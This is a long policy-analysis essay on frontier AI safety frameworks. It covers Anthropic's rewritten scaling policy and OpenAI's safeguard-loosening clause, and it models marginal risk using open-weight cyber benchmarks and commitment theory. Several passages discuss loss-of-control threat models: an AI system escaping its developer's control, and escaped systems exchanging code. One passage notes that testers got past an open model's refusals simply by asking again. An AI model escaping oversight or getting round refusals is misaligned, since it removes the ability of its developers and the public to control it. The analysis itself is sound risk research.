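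None of the later clauses requires as much. OpenAI must announce an adjustment, but it must also find that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, so its announcement would be reassuring, while METR's version would have raised an alarm. Anthropic's 2024 footnote was closer to METR's idea because it would have required the company to acknowledge the overall level of risk and lobby for regulation. Karnofsky now thinks METR expected too much of capability tests and politicians, and he would tone down the language about immediate danger.

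Early advocates differed on how much such policies were meant to bring about a pause. Paul Christiano, whose research centre METR grew out of, argued in October 2023 that policies like Anthropic's reduced risk partly by making a pause more likely if protections weren't ready in time. Karnofsky wrote that year that he hoped for a broad consensus around conditional pausing, which would lead to regulation. In a 2024 essay he suggested a clause that would release a developer if someone outside the scheme was close to building more capable models. He now says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. His earlier writing mostly supports this, though a reader of Christiano could reasonably have expected the policies to do more to bring one about.

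### If the careful stop, the careless set the pace

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) bases its case on the collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the others would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research and to "advance the public benefit". Jared Kaplan made the same argument more briefly in his remark about competitors "blazing ahead", which PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reprinted from *Time*.

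Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", and the sentence was still in the July 2026 version. The company was therefore giving a reason not to bind itself in advance, and had not yet used the argument to excuse a particular release.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the argument more positively in October 2026. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI had listed nine of the company's actions that troubled him, including the rewritten policy. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei replied that Anthropic's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which it shows that a company can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for everyone. He said this works far better if the company is at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises Amodei's defence of the policy change as a need for flexibility.

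Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused alone in today's political climate and tried to raise the alarm, it would look deluded, and its rivals would find it easier to recruit and raise money. He expects some companies not far behind the frontier to treat the pause as an opportunity. He therefore rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties would gain from mutual restraint but each is tempted to cheat, because he doesn't think all the companies want restraint. He also thinks the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, so falling behind could make an agreed slowdown harder to get.

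Some evidence supports the claim about influence. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that some companies later built filters against bioweapon misuse like its own. This suggests that other developers copy a company at the frontier. But the argument depends heavily on how quickly they would stop copying a company that had paused for three months, or for a year, and this evidence doesn't show that.

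The bigger problem is that a company that thinks it is the careful one can use this argument to justify almost anything. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if it leads the field and a 20% chance if its nearest rival does. By this argument it should keep going. It should still keep going if its own figure rises to 19%, and if the rival's rises to 40%, it can accept 39%. The comparison never sets a level of danger at which the developer must stop. Three companies could also each put their own figure at 10% and the other two at 20%, and all three would carry on, though at most one could be right.

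Anthropic doesn't take the argument that far. It keeps some safeguards whatever its rivals do, promises to delay in two of the three scenarios in Appendix A, and says it is free to pause in other cases. Karnofsky would not want the company to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like a real alternative, and he can imagine circumstances in which it should pause alone. But these limits come from the judgement of the people in charge, and a less scrupulous company could make the same argument without them.

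A developer can also hold back a model for a while without leaving the race, though the argument tends to treat a pause as all-or-nothing. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic had kept its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026, and that this had probably used up a good part of a lead of several months. By his account, the delay did not end the company's influence, which is a reason to doubt the strong form of the argument, at least for delays of that length by a company that is ahead. In November he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the dangers of AI depend heavily on its builders' choices, including whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back "when something looks wrong".

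### Promises that nobody expects a company to keep

Anthropic could have left its old wording in place and hoped never to need it. Karnofsky does not believe that any frontier developer would pause or slow down much on its own because of a policy like this, so he sees little harm in companies admitting it. Regulators might conclude from the rewrite that companies don't plan to take the most demanding precautions alone, and that governments can't leave the matter to companies. He thinks both conclusions are correct, and that the first would be correct even if Anthropic had changed nothing. He didn't want to keep accepting the daily burdens of the old policy to prevent regulators from learning the truth.

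Anthropic makes a narrower version of this argument. Its old policy called for higher levels of protection, ASL-4 and ASL-5, but left them largely undefined. In its announcement, Anthropic says it could have defined them so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy. If it had defined them strictly, it might have been unable to comply without help from other developers and governments. A promise to build certain protections or stop becomes a promise to stop if nobody can build them. Karnofsky expected Anthropic to face this problem soon. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to secure the models against state-backed attackers by then without pausing, possibly for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

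To illustrate the difficulty, Anthropic quotes RAND as saying that Security Level 5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, is "currently not possible". But Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry call for roughly Level 4, which Williams and Freund identify with the old ASL-4 security standard. Karnofsky believes Level 4 is also out of reach for a company that wants to keep pace, and he may be right, but RAND's remark about Level 5 doesn't establish that.

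The case for candour in 2026 is strong, but it also implies that Anthropic had been misleading people since 2023 with a promise it could not keep. Habryka says the company's employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if its competitors did not. He has also said that he has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made important decisions because of it. Whatever was promised, some people did not expect the company to drop it.

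A commitment also becomes more credible when it requires less of the company, and one that promises only what it already intended to do will keep its word. Outsiders can then predict its behaviour more accurately, which is useful, but the promise doesn't restrain the company any further. The defenders need one of their other arguments to show that the honest version also makes the company safer.

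### When crossing a threshold costs too much

A capability threshold has no effect until someone at the company is willing to say that a model has crossed it. If saying so would stop the company's work for years, everyone involved has a reason to find that the model falls just short. This is the defenders' most distinctive argument, because it implies that a stricter promise can leave a company knowing less about its own models.

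Karnofsky makes this case from experience. Under the old policy, he writes, staff would have faced constant pressure to argue either that a model was below the threshold or that its safeguards met the required standard, because the alternative was an outcome he considered dire for Anthropic and the world. He says the perceived requirements were already damaging the company's risk assessment as it tried to prepare for ASL-4. Williams and Freund accept the point and list it as a second justification for rewriting the policy, alongside the collective action problem.

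The official announcement describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which the threat of a pause could easily bend someone's judgement, though it doesn't say that this was happening. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. Two experts could honestly disagree, on the same evidence, about whether a model had crossed the line, and a company with a lot to lose would presumably prefer the one who said it hadn't.

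Anthropic's record in such cases is more mixed. In May 2025 it was unsure whether a model needed ASL-3 protections and applied them anyway, the opposite of what the argument predicts. But Anthropic says it put those protections in place "at reasonable costs", and the argument is about thresholds with ruinous consequences. The nearest thing to a test of it came on 10 February 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own.

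Two weeks later the new policy abolished that threshold, along with the duty to make the case. A critic could say that Anthropic removed an obligation shortly before it fell due. Karnofsky dates his push for the rewrite to February 2025, which counts against the simplest version of that charge. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although the threshold didn't require one. None of this shows that its verdict on the model was wrong. Neither Karnofsky nor Williams and Freund give an example of a model that Anthropic placed on the wrong side of a threshold, so the claim about distortion rests on a plausible incentive and an insider's account of the pressure.

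In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the new automated-research threshold, which carried no automatic pause. Its willingness to say so also fits the argument. But the declaration appeared in a prospectus, where hiding a material fact can be a legal problem, so the softer policy may not be the reason for it.

Even if the distortion is real, removing the consequence is an odd way to fix it. A company that loses nothing by crossing a threshold can report the crossing honestly, but the threshold then has less effect on what the company does next. The obvious alternative is to keep the consequence and let someone it doesn't affect decide whether the threshold has been crossed. Karnofsky likes outside review but calls it experimental, and the new policy requires it only for highly capable models whose Risk Reports are significantly redacted. Anthropic's leaders could still be tempted,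 though less strongly than before, to avoid calling a model highly capable, because that label can trigger outside review and, in two of the scenarios in Appendix A, an obligation to delay.

### Telling others what would bring restraint

A company that would be more careful if its rivals were can help bring that about by saying so. A rival holding back on safety only because it fears losing ground would learn that Anthropic is ready to match it. Anthropic makes this argument briefly at the start of Appendix A, saying that such commitments "may help avoid an inadvertent 'race to the bottom'", provided that other developers care about safety and show their work. The industry-wide recommendations send a similar signal to governments. Anthropic says they would probably be best carried out by having third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good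 enough.

Karnofsky describes the appendix less favorably than the policy does. He calls it an attempt to signal intentions, with low upsides and low downsides, and thinks that solving the coordination problem would take a different mechanism. He didn't want firmer terms because Anthropic knows little about its rivals' safeguards, or about models they are still training or using only in-house. A rule that Anthropic must pause unless it had proof of what its rivals were doing could commit it to a very costly step that nobody thought was a good idea. But he thinks the commitments could significantly counter a race to the bottom if every relevant company took the same approach.

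A signal like this has to be specific enough for someone to act on, and Anthropic's mostly isn't. To satisfy the condition, a rival would have to produce a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained, but Anthropic warns in the policy that developers may have very different views of what a good risk assessment looks like. Karnofsky has written a document about the circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but it is private, though he may adapt it for publication. Until he does, no rival or government can try to bring those circumstances about.

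The signal also works only on companies that want mutual restraint, and Karnofsky believes some companies near the frontier don't. OpenAI's clause is a weaker signal still, since it states what would make OpenAI loosen its safeguards but not what would make it tighten them. So far, the signaling argument has the least support of any the defenders make. The recommendations to governments are more useful, because a legislature can enact them without waiting for the least careful company to agree.

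### Goals a company can reach

Finally, Karnofsky argues that people in a company work hardest towards a target that is ambitious but achievable. If the target is out of reach, he thinks they argue about definitions or ignore it. The new policy therefore has a Frontier Safety Roadmap alongside the Risk Reports. The Roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic will grade itself on. The goals are expressly "not hard commitments".

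Karnofsky's best example is Anthropic's work against jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get a model past its restrictions. The old policy required strong protection against anyone using jailbreaks to get help with chemical or biological weapons. Researchers gave priority to a new kind of filter, Constitutional Classifiers, largely because of that requirement. Engineers then had to build the filters into the live product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the same rules onto other companies' platforms. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something very like the policy, though he isn't sure it was worth the effort.

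Security went less well. People disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required, and depending on the interpretation, it was either achievable but unambitious or ambitious but out of reach. The company hired and built more than it otherwise would have, but it also put a lot of work into a few measures, especially limits on how much data can leave its systems. Karnofsky has mixed feelings about that emphasis.

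He also gives an example of publication changing how people behave. In May 2025 Anthropic published a report on how its ASL-3 safeguards worked. Since then, when someone has proposed weakening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues have often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in its next update. No rule forbade these changes, but having to explain them made people more careful. This is probably the best evidence for the new approach, because it involves disclosure without any threat to stop.

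The work on jailbreaks is much weaker evidence, since it happened under the old policy. Anthropic says it wanted that policy to make safeguards a requirement for launching and training new models, and that it developed better filters to comply. This success is evidence that an achievable requirement can work when a launch depends on it, but it doesn't show that an achievable goal would have worked as well with nothing at stake. Karnofsky calls it "very much an open question" whether the Roadmap will be as powerful as the commitments it replaced, though he is fairly optimistic.

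The Roadmap's early results don't settle the question. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two of its goals by launching its "moonshot" security projects and finishing an internal report on how different rules for keeping data could improve its safeguards. Any company can start a project or write a report, and a harder test will be whether the projects make Anthropic's models more difficult to steal.

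Other companies could adopt the same format and put very little in it. Karnofsky admits that the policy's text does little to make Roadmaps or Risk Reports good. He relies on employees who believe in the work and on pressure from outsiders who compare companies' reports. Anthropic has since opened itself to more scrutiny than the policy required in February. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the company was giving outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices.

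### GovAI's mixed assessment

Williams and Freund have no stake in defending the rewrite, and at first they disliked it, mainly because it dropped the promise to pause. They think breaking that promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and that admitting to unacceptable danger in a Risk Report and then justifying deployment anyway will not get the same reaction. A real pause would also have been a convincing sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have pushed others to act. They conclude that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

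Williams and Freund came round to the change partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also thought that dropping the promise and explaining why was better than pausing and falling behind, or than keeping the promise and invoking the old escape clause, provided that new measures came with the change. They especially value the Risk Reports because these cover models used only inside the company and give the reasons for going ahead. No other frontier developer was then doing this in a structured way.

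They approve with reservations, since Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, and so will be "grading its own homework". They argue that if the underlying problem is collective action, the company should be pressing governments for stronger rules, and it seems to be doing less of this than its own reasoning calls for. In their view, whether the rewrite does good overall will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

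They also think Anthropic gave up more than its own argument required. It could have promised, whatever its rivals did, to devote a minimum budget or number of staff to the Roadmap's goals. It could also have required the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. These promises would be a small burden and would not give any rival the lead, so the fear of careless rivals is no reason to leave them out.

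## Whether one developer's safeguards matter when others have none

Loosening clauses depend on the factual premise that once a rival has a dangerous model without safeguards, one more developer can lower its own safeguards without adding much danger. Anthropic relied on this premise in its 2024 footnote, and OpenAI allows an adjustment only if the premise is met. The premise holds best when a second unprotected model only duplicates what the first already offers, but it fails if each one can cause a separate catastrophe.

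The marginal risk of a developer lowering its safeguards is the total chance of catastrophe if it lowers them minus the total chance if it keeps them, with everyone else's conduct held fixed. Developers like this measure because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a difference is usually easier to estimate than a total when the event is rare.

The answer depends heavily on the baseline used to measure added risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers often don't make clear which one they mean. OpenAI uses both: it compares a model with the tools of 2021 to decide whether the model has crossed its biological threshold, but under its loosening clause it compares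 the model with what rivals have built since.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The examples below therefore use percentage points.

### Two cases with five developers

Imagine five developers with equally capable models. Each adds a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe if it has safeguards and 5% if it doesn't.

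In one case the dangers are independent, as they might be if each company's own system could escape its control. The world avoids a catastrophe that year only if all five companies do, so if *k* of them have no safeguards, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^(5−k) × 0.95^k. In the other case, a person who wants to misuse a model picks the least protected one, so the total risk equals the risk from that model's developer alone.

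| Developers without safeguards | Independent dangers: total risk | Added by the latest to loosen | Misuser picks the weakest: total risk | Added by the latest to loosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | – | 1% | – |
| 1 | 8.7% | 3.8 points | 5% | 4 points |
| 2 | 12.4% | 3.7 points | 5% | 0 |
| 3 | 16.0% | 3.5 points | 5% | 0 |
| 4 | 19.4% | 3.4 points | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 3.3 points | 5% | 0 |

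One developer's safeguards still matter when another has none if the dangers from each are independent, because the second developer to loosen its safeguards does almost as much damage as the first. When a misuser instead picks the model with the weakest safeguards, a second developer's loosening adds no immediate risk. It can still keep risk high later, because if the first developer restores its safeguards, total risk falls back to 1% only if nobody else has loosened theirs in the meantime.

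Real misuse falls somewhere between the two cases. Williams and colleagues write that for misuse risk to stay flat when a second developer loosens its safeguards, bad actors must know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two unprotected models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, since models have different strengths. If a fifth of would-be misusers stick with the model they already know, then in a rough blend of the two cases the second developer adds about 0.7 points. That is much less than 3.7, but the developer decides whether it counts as "meaningful".

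Loss-of-control risk isn't fully independent across developers either, because they build their models in similar ways. *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post that criticizes the whole concept, grants this in a footnote. Suppose the shared method is dangerous in one year out of ten. In such a year each developer has a 10% chance of catastrophe with safeguards and 50% without, and in other years there is no danger. The averages are still 1% and 5%. Total risk is now 4.1% when all five developers are careful, 6.7% when one is not and 8.2% when two are not. The second developer to go without safeguards still adds about 1.5 points, though this is less than half as much as before.

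Marginal risk also shrinks when total risk gets very high, which makes it an awkward safety test. A commenter on the same post imagined developers who are each 80% likely to build a system capable of killing everyone. The first such system decides the outcome, and it has only a 10% chance of being safe. With two developers, the chance that everyone dies is 86.4%, and with three it is 89.3%. The third developer adds less than three points, so it looks fairly harmless by this measure, even though it has joined a project that will probably kill everyone.

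### When the careful developer has the better model

Both cases assume equally capable models, but the company with safeguards often has the stronger one. If a careless rival's weaker model creates only a 2% risk, and a misuser can choose freely between the two, the total risk is 2%. If the leading developer then drops its own safeguards, the misuser will switch to its better model, and the total will rise by three percentage points to 5%, even though the misuser needs only one model.

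The best evidence on this comes from open-weight models. Anyone can download their weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and remove the safeguards, and the developer can't monitor or recall the copies. Epoch AI, which tracks these models on its page *Open-weight models*, found in October 2026 that the best of them for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. As of May, the average gap since January on Epoch's index of general ability was four months.

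The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar result in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. In the network attack, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" in cyber than the strongest closed American models.

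A few months can therefore make a large difference. In April 2026 AISI saw some of the biggest jumps in cyber ability in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 since it began testing, and it couldn't tell whether open models would match them. A developer that removed the safeguards from its newest model because an open one had none would be giving attackers abilities they might otherwise have waited half a year for. The argument for loosening safeguards gets stronger as the model ages and open models catch up.

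The measured gap could be somewhat too large. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a release adds little risk if it only copies abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. But it warns that a comparison on release day isn't enough to judge the risk, since users can later retrain the model and weaken its protections further.

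OpenAI's clause lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires for new and old models alike in a whole capability area, once a rival's model has crossed the same threshold as OpenAI's own. This applies even if OpenAI's model is far past that threshold. The condition about overall risk could still stop OpenAI from removing the safeguards on its best model, but requiring the rival's model to be at least as capable as OpenAI's would be clearer.

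### A baseline that rises with each release

Even an accurate comparison can mislead if developers keep updating the baseline, because small increases can add up (the "boiling frog" effect). If the industry releases ten models a year, and each is allowed to raise total risk by 5% of its current level and does so, a total that starts at 1% reaches 4.3% after three years, though no single release adds more than about 0.2 percentage points. A fixed ceiling of 2% would have blocked the fifteenth release, while a test against the latest baseline would have allowed all thirty.

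A developer could even game such a test by splitting one large increase into small steps, as the LessWrong critic points out. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging new models against existing ones a "slippery slope" and warns especially about open-weight releases, because a company cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases can compound. Its first edition, from January 2025, suggested checking marginal increases against a separate standard so that they could not accumulate unnoticed.

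Other industries usually start from total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which an organisation decides how much risk is tolerable and then checks how much remains after its safeguards. AI developers rarely state their risk tolerance in a usable form. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company it graded less than 25% for defining that tolerance in terms outsiders could verify. It also marked Google DeepMind down for letting comparisons with competitors justify deployment.

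Anthropic partly addresses this problem by requiring its Risk Reports to cover the absolute risk that remains from each threat. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution is small. Readers could then see the total risk rising from one report to the next, but they would have no agreed level at which to object because the policy sets no numerical ceiling.

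Developers' expectations alone can also raise the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if the baseline includes systems developers expect their rivals to build, each developer may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. OpenAI's requirement of confirmation guards against this, but the "on track" wording in Anthropic's old footnote did not.

### What staying in the race is worth

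The two cases also leave out how one developer's choices influence the others. Anthropic worries that if a careful developer pauses, careless ones will set the pace. With independent dangers and one careless rival, total risk is 8.7%. If a careful developer pauses, the total drops to 7.8% because its 1% risk is gone. But if the careless rival picks up the paused developer's customers and staff and moves faster, raising its own risk from 5% to 6%, the pause no longer lowers total risk.

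This is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, but a much weaker one for dropping safeguards. A developer that drops them and keeps going raises its own risk from 1% to 5%. To offset that increase through influence, it would have to get the careless rival to cut its risk from 5% to 1%, and it is hard to imagine a company managing that when it has just loosened its own rules.

The argument is stronger when the safeguards would take years to build, because waiting for them would mean a long pause. Protection against state-backed thieves may take that long. This is less plausible for misuse filters, which Anthropic has already put in place at what it considers a reasonable cost.

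### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

A loosening clause is easiest to defend for cyberattacks that free models can already carry out. Attackers are used to trying new tools, and switching to a free model may save them money. AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 per run with the older closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. The open models' safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

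The danger extends beyond simulations. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes that had not yet shipped to users into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. If a closed model refused the same request today, a determined attacker could use GLM-5.3 instead. Uren (2026) goes further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreeing with Western cybersecurity agencies that powerful offensive abilities can no longer be kept from malicious users.

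Safeguards on the newest models still matter when other models have none. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed systems to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools without safeguards. Even six months is valuable if defenders use it. A defensible clause would let a developer relax its filters for the kinds of attack that an open model can already assist about as well, but require it to keep them for anything only frontier models can do. The clause would also have to account for less skilled attackers, who may not bother to set up an open model.

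There is less evidence on open models for biological weapons, and AISI says its cyber results can't be carried over to other fields. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and that it refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. So a capable alternative without working safeguards probably exists, which supports the premise to some extent.

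Novices most need a model's help, and they may be the least likely to know which open model is best or how to run it. In a May 2025 analysis, Anthropic also attributed the danger at its lower biological threshold to large numbers of people having access to unguarded models. If that is right, removing the filters from a popular chatbot adds risk even when an equally capable open model exists, because it gives many more people access to an unguarded model.

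The stakes also differ, because a software company can often repair a flaw within days, but nobody can recall a pathogen that has started to spread. Accepting the 0.7 points in the blended example to avoid the cost of a filter would be a very bad trade. A loosening clause for biology could be justified if a free model were at least as capable and just as easy to use, and if almost everyone who wanted to misuse it already knew about it. A developer would struggle to show all of that. The case would be even weaker if the careless rival's model were closed, because the rival could repair its safeguards the following week.

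### Theft and loss of control

A thief seems to gain little from stealing a model's weights, but only if anyone can already download a comparable model. Google DeepMind's passage on adjusting security levels uses this reasoning. Williams and colleagues think the European Union's code of practice for AI developers allows developers to make this comparison with open models when setting security, but they are less sure that it does so for other safeguards.

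A rival that merely has weak security is different, because a thief may try to steal its model and fail. If thieves target all five developers and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, a second poorly defended company adds almost as much to the chance of at least one theft as the first. Thieves will also care about how capable a model is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that closed models are on average more capable than open ones, and that a stolen one might come without any of its protections.

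The same report also estimates that some security measures, such as securing hardware supply chains and buildings, would take years, so a developer that relaxed its security because of a careless rival could not restore it quickly once its own models became more capable than the rival's. A developer can therefore defend lower security for an older model that is no better than what people can download, but not for its newest one.

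There is almost no case for a loosening clause when the risk is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can stop it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping control, and note that a second such model could double the probability of an escape. Several escaped systems might also make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code. The LessWrong critic compares this to a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, which would be no safer if another laboratory turned out to be just as badly run.

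Loss of control also has no earlier level of risk to measure against. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calculates marginal risk by first estimating how often a harm would occur without language models, but makes an exception for loss of control for this reason. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* likewise favors using marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than for dangers it creates, such as systems going rogue. Several developers might fail for the same reason because they share methods. But each company's safeguards would still reduce the total risk unless another company's unprotected system were certain to cause the catastrophe whenever its own would.

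OpenAI's clause doesn't make this distinction. For a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI requires safeguards against malicious users before external release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. The clause applies to the whole capability area, so a rival's poorly protected cyber model could in principle give OpenAI grounds to relax both kinds. The overall-risk condition, read honestly, would rule out relaxing the safeguards against misbehaviour in nearly every case. OpenAI could exclude those safeguards from the clause and lose very little flexibility that it could properly use.

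## Which kind of promise binds a developer more

A promise is credible if whoever makes it would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Critics of escape clauses conclude that a commitment should have no exits, while defenders conclude that a company should not promise a sacrifice it would never make. Economists and political scientists had much the same disagreement about tariffs and inflation long before AI safety frameworks existed. Their answer depends mostly on how much the promise-maker would lose by breaking a promise outright and how much it would lose by using an escape clause.

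### Giving up freedom on purpose

The theory of credible commitment draws heavily on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, who noticed that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who thinks a house is worth $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. If the seller knows the buyer values the house at $20,000, the buyer gains nothing by saying "not a dollar more." But suppose the buyer has made an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

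Companies rarely make such bets. Schelling says the right to be sued is valuable because it lets a company make promises that others will rely on, such as repaying a loan. A voluntary safety framework usually gives nobody grounds to sue, so the developer pledges its reputation instead. According to Schelling, this works only if both the promise and the outcome are public. He also warns that visible loopholes make a threat less credible, and advises leaving as little room for judgement as possible. By that standard, OpenAI's "meaningfully increase" and Anthropic's "strong argument" are poor terms, because an outsider could rarely show that the company had failed to meet them.

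Schelling also describes how people get out of commitments that have no escape clause, so his argument supports the critics less than it seems to. They reinterpret the original promise so that giving way appears consistent with it. Removing the escape clause would not stop a developer from doing this by concluding that its model falls just short of a capability threshold.

The buyer in Schelling's example also binds himself in order to change what the seller does. A promise to pause regardless of what rivals do may restrain the developer that makes it, but a rival that wants to win has no reason to slow down in response.

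### One developer and two prices

Suppose a developer has promised to delay its models until their safeguards are ready. It loses 2 by delaying when its rivals are careful and 10 when they race, in units that combine sales and reputation. If it breaks an unconditional promise, it loses *R* in trust among staff, customers and regulators. If it invokes an escape clause, it loses *k* from the work of making the case and the embarrassment of announcing it. The developer chooses the option with the smallest loss. Suppose also, for now, that it can invoke the clause only if its rivals really are racing.

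| Cost of a broken promise (*R*) | Cost of invoking the clause (*k*) | What the developer does when rivals race |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No clause | Breaks its promise and pays 5 |
| 5 | 1 | Invokes the clause and pays 1 |
| 5 | 11 | Ignores the clause, breaks its promise and pays 5 |
| 12 | No clause | Restrains itself and pays 10 |
| 12 | 1 | Invokes the clause and pays 1 |
| 12 | 11 | Restrains itself and pays 10 |

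If *R* is 5, the developer breaks an unconditional promise as soon as rivals race. Adding a clause then loses no restraint and lets the developer keep its word, which is roughly how Karnofsky sees Anthropic's old policy. If *R* is 12, the unconditional promise would have held, and a clause with a *k* of 1 removes that restraint. If *k* is 11, the developer doesn't invoke the clause and the restraint holds. So a clause does the damage critics fear only if the penalty for breaking the promise (*R*) is above 10 and the penalty for invoking the clause (*k*) is below 10.

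This is a problem for some of the critics. Yudkowsky's complaint that nearly every AI company reneges "as soon as the bill comes due" implies that *R* is small. If he is right, adding an escape clause loses little, because the promise would have failed anyway. The critics can reply that *R* is small partly because companies keep giving themselves escape clauses, but they would then have to show that breaking a firm promise would bring a much larger penalty.

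The defenders have a problem too, because the developer itself judges whether the clause's condition holds. If it lost the same 1 for invoking the clause falsely, it would do so even when its rivals were careful, since it would lose 2 by restraining itself. It would then abandon restraint in a case where even the weak promise had held it back. To prevent this, the developer has to lose more than 2 for a false claim. With an *R* of 5 and a *k* of 3, it restrains itself when its rivals are careful and uses the clause when they race. In this model, a developer with so little reputation at stake will not restrain itself more than that.

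A company may also accept a promise with an escape clause when it would refuse one without. Suppose *R* is 12 and rivals race in half of all years. An unconditional promise costs the company an average of 6 a year, while one with a clause at *k* = 3 costs 2.5. If having a safety policy is worth 4 a year to the company, perhaps because it helps with hiring, it will accept only the promise with the clause. The public then gets restraint in half of all years instead of none. This is a good argument for offering clauses to companies that have promised nothing, but not for adding one to an existing promise.

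### Escape clauses in trade agreements

Most trade agreements let a government raise a tariff temporarily when imports badly hurt one of its industries. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two governments that have agreed on low tariffs but cannot predict how hard their own industries will lobby against them. In each period, a government can keep its tariffs low, use the escape clause and incur a penalty *k*, or cheat and end the cooperation for good. It keeps its tariffs low when the gain from cheating is below *k*, and usually escapes when the gain is larger. But it cheats if both the gain and *k* are too large compared with the value of future cooperation, which corresponds to *R* in the one-developer model.

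Rosendorff and Milner conclude that governments would use an escape clause "all the time" if it carried no penalty, which would make the agreement meaningless. If the penalty is too high, a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement. Some penalty between these extremes leaves both governments at least as well off as they would be without the clause, because tolerating an occasional lapse prevents a permanent break. A government that uses the clause accepts the penalty voluntarily and in public, to show that it intends to return to the agreement.

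The history of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, suggests that governments use an exit less often when its terms are more demanding. The main escape clause, Article XIX, required strong proof of injury and entitled the affected exporters to compensation or retaliation. Governments invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They could more easily impose antidumping duties on goods sold at unfairly low prices, and they did so more than 2,000 times in the three decades after 1970. In the 1990s negotiators tried to move governments back to Article XIX by banning another easy alternative and introducing a three-year suspension of the right to retaliate.

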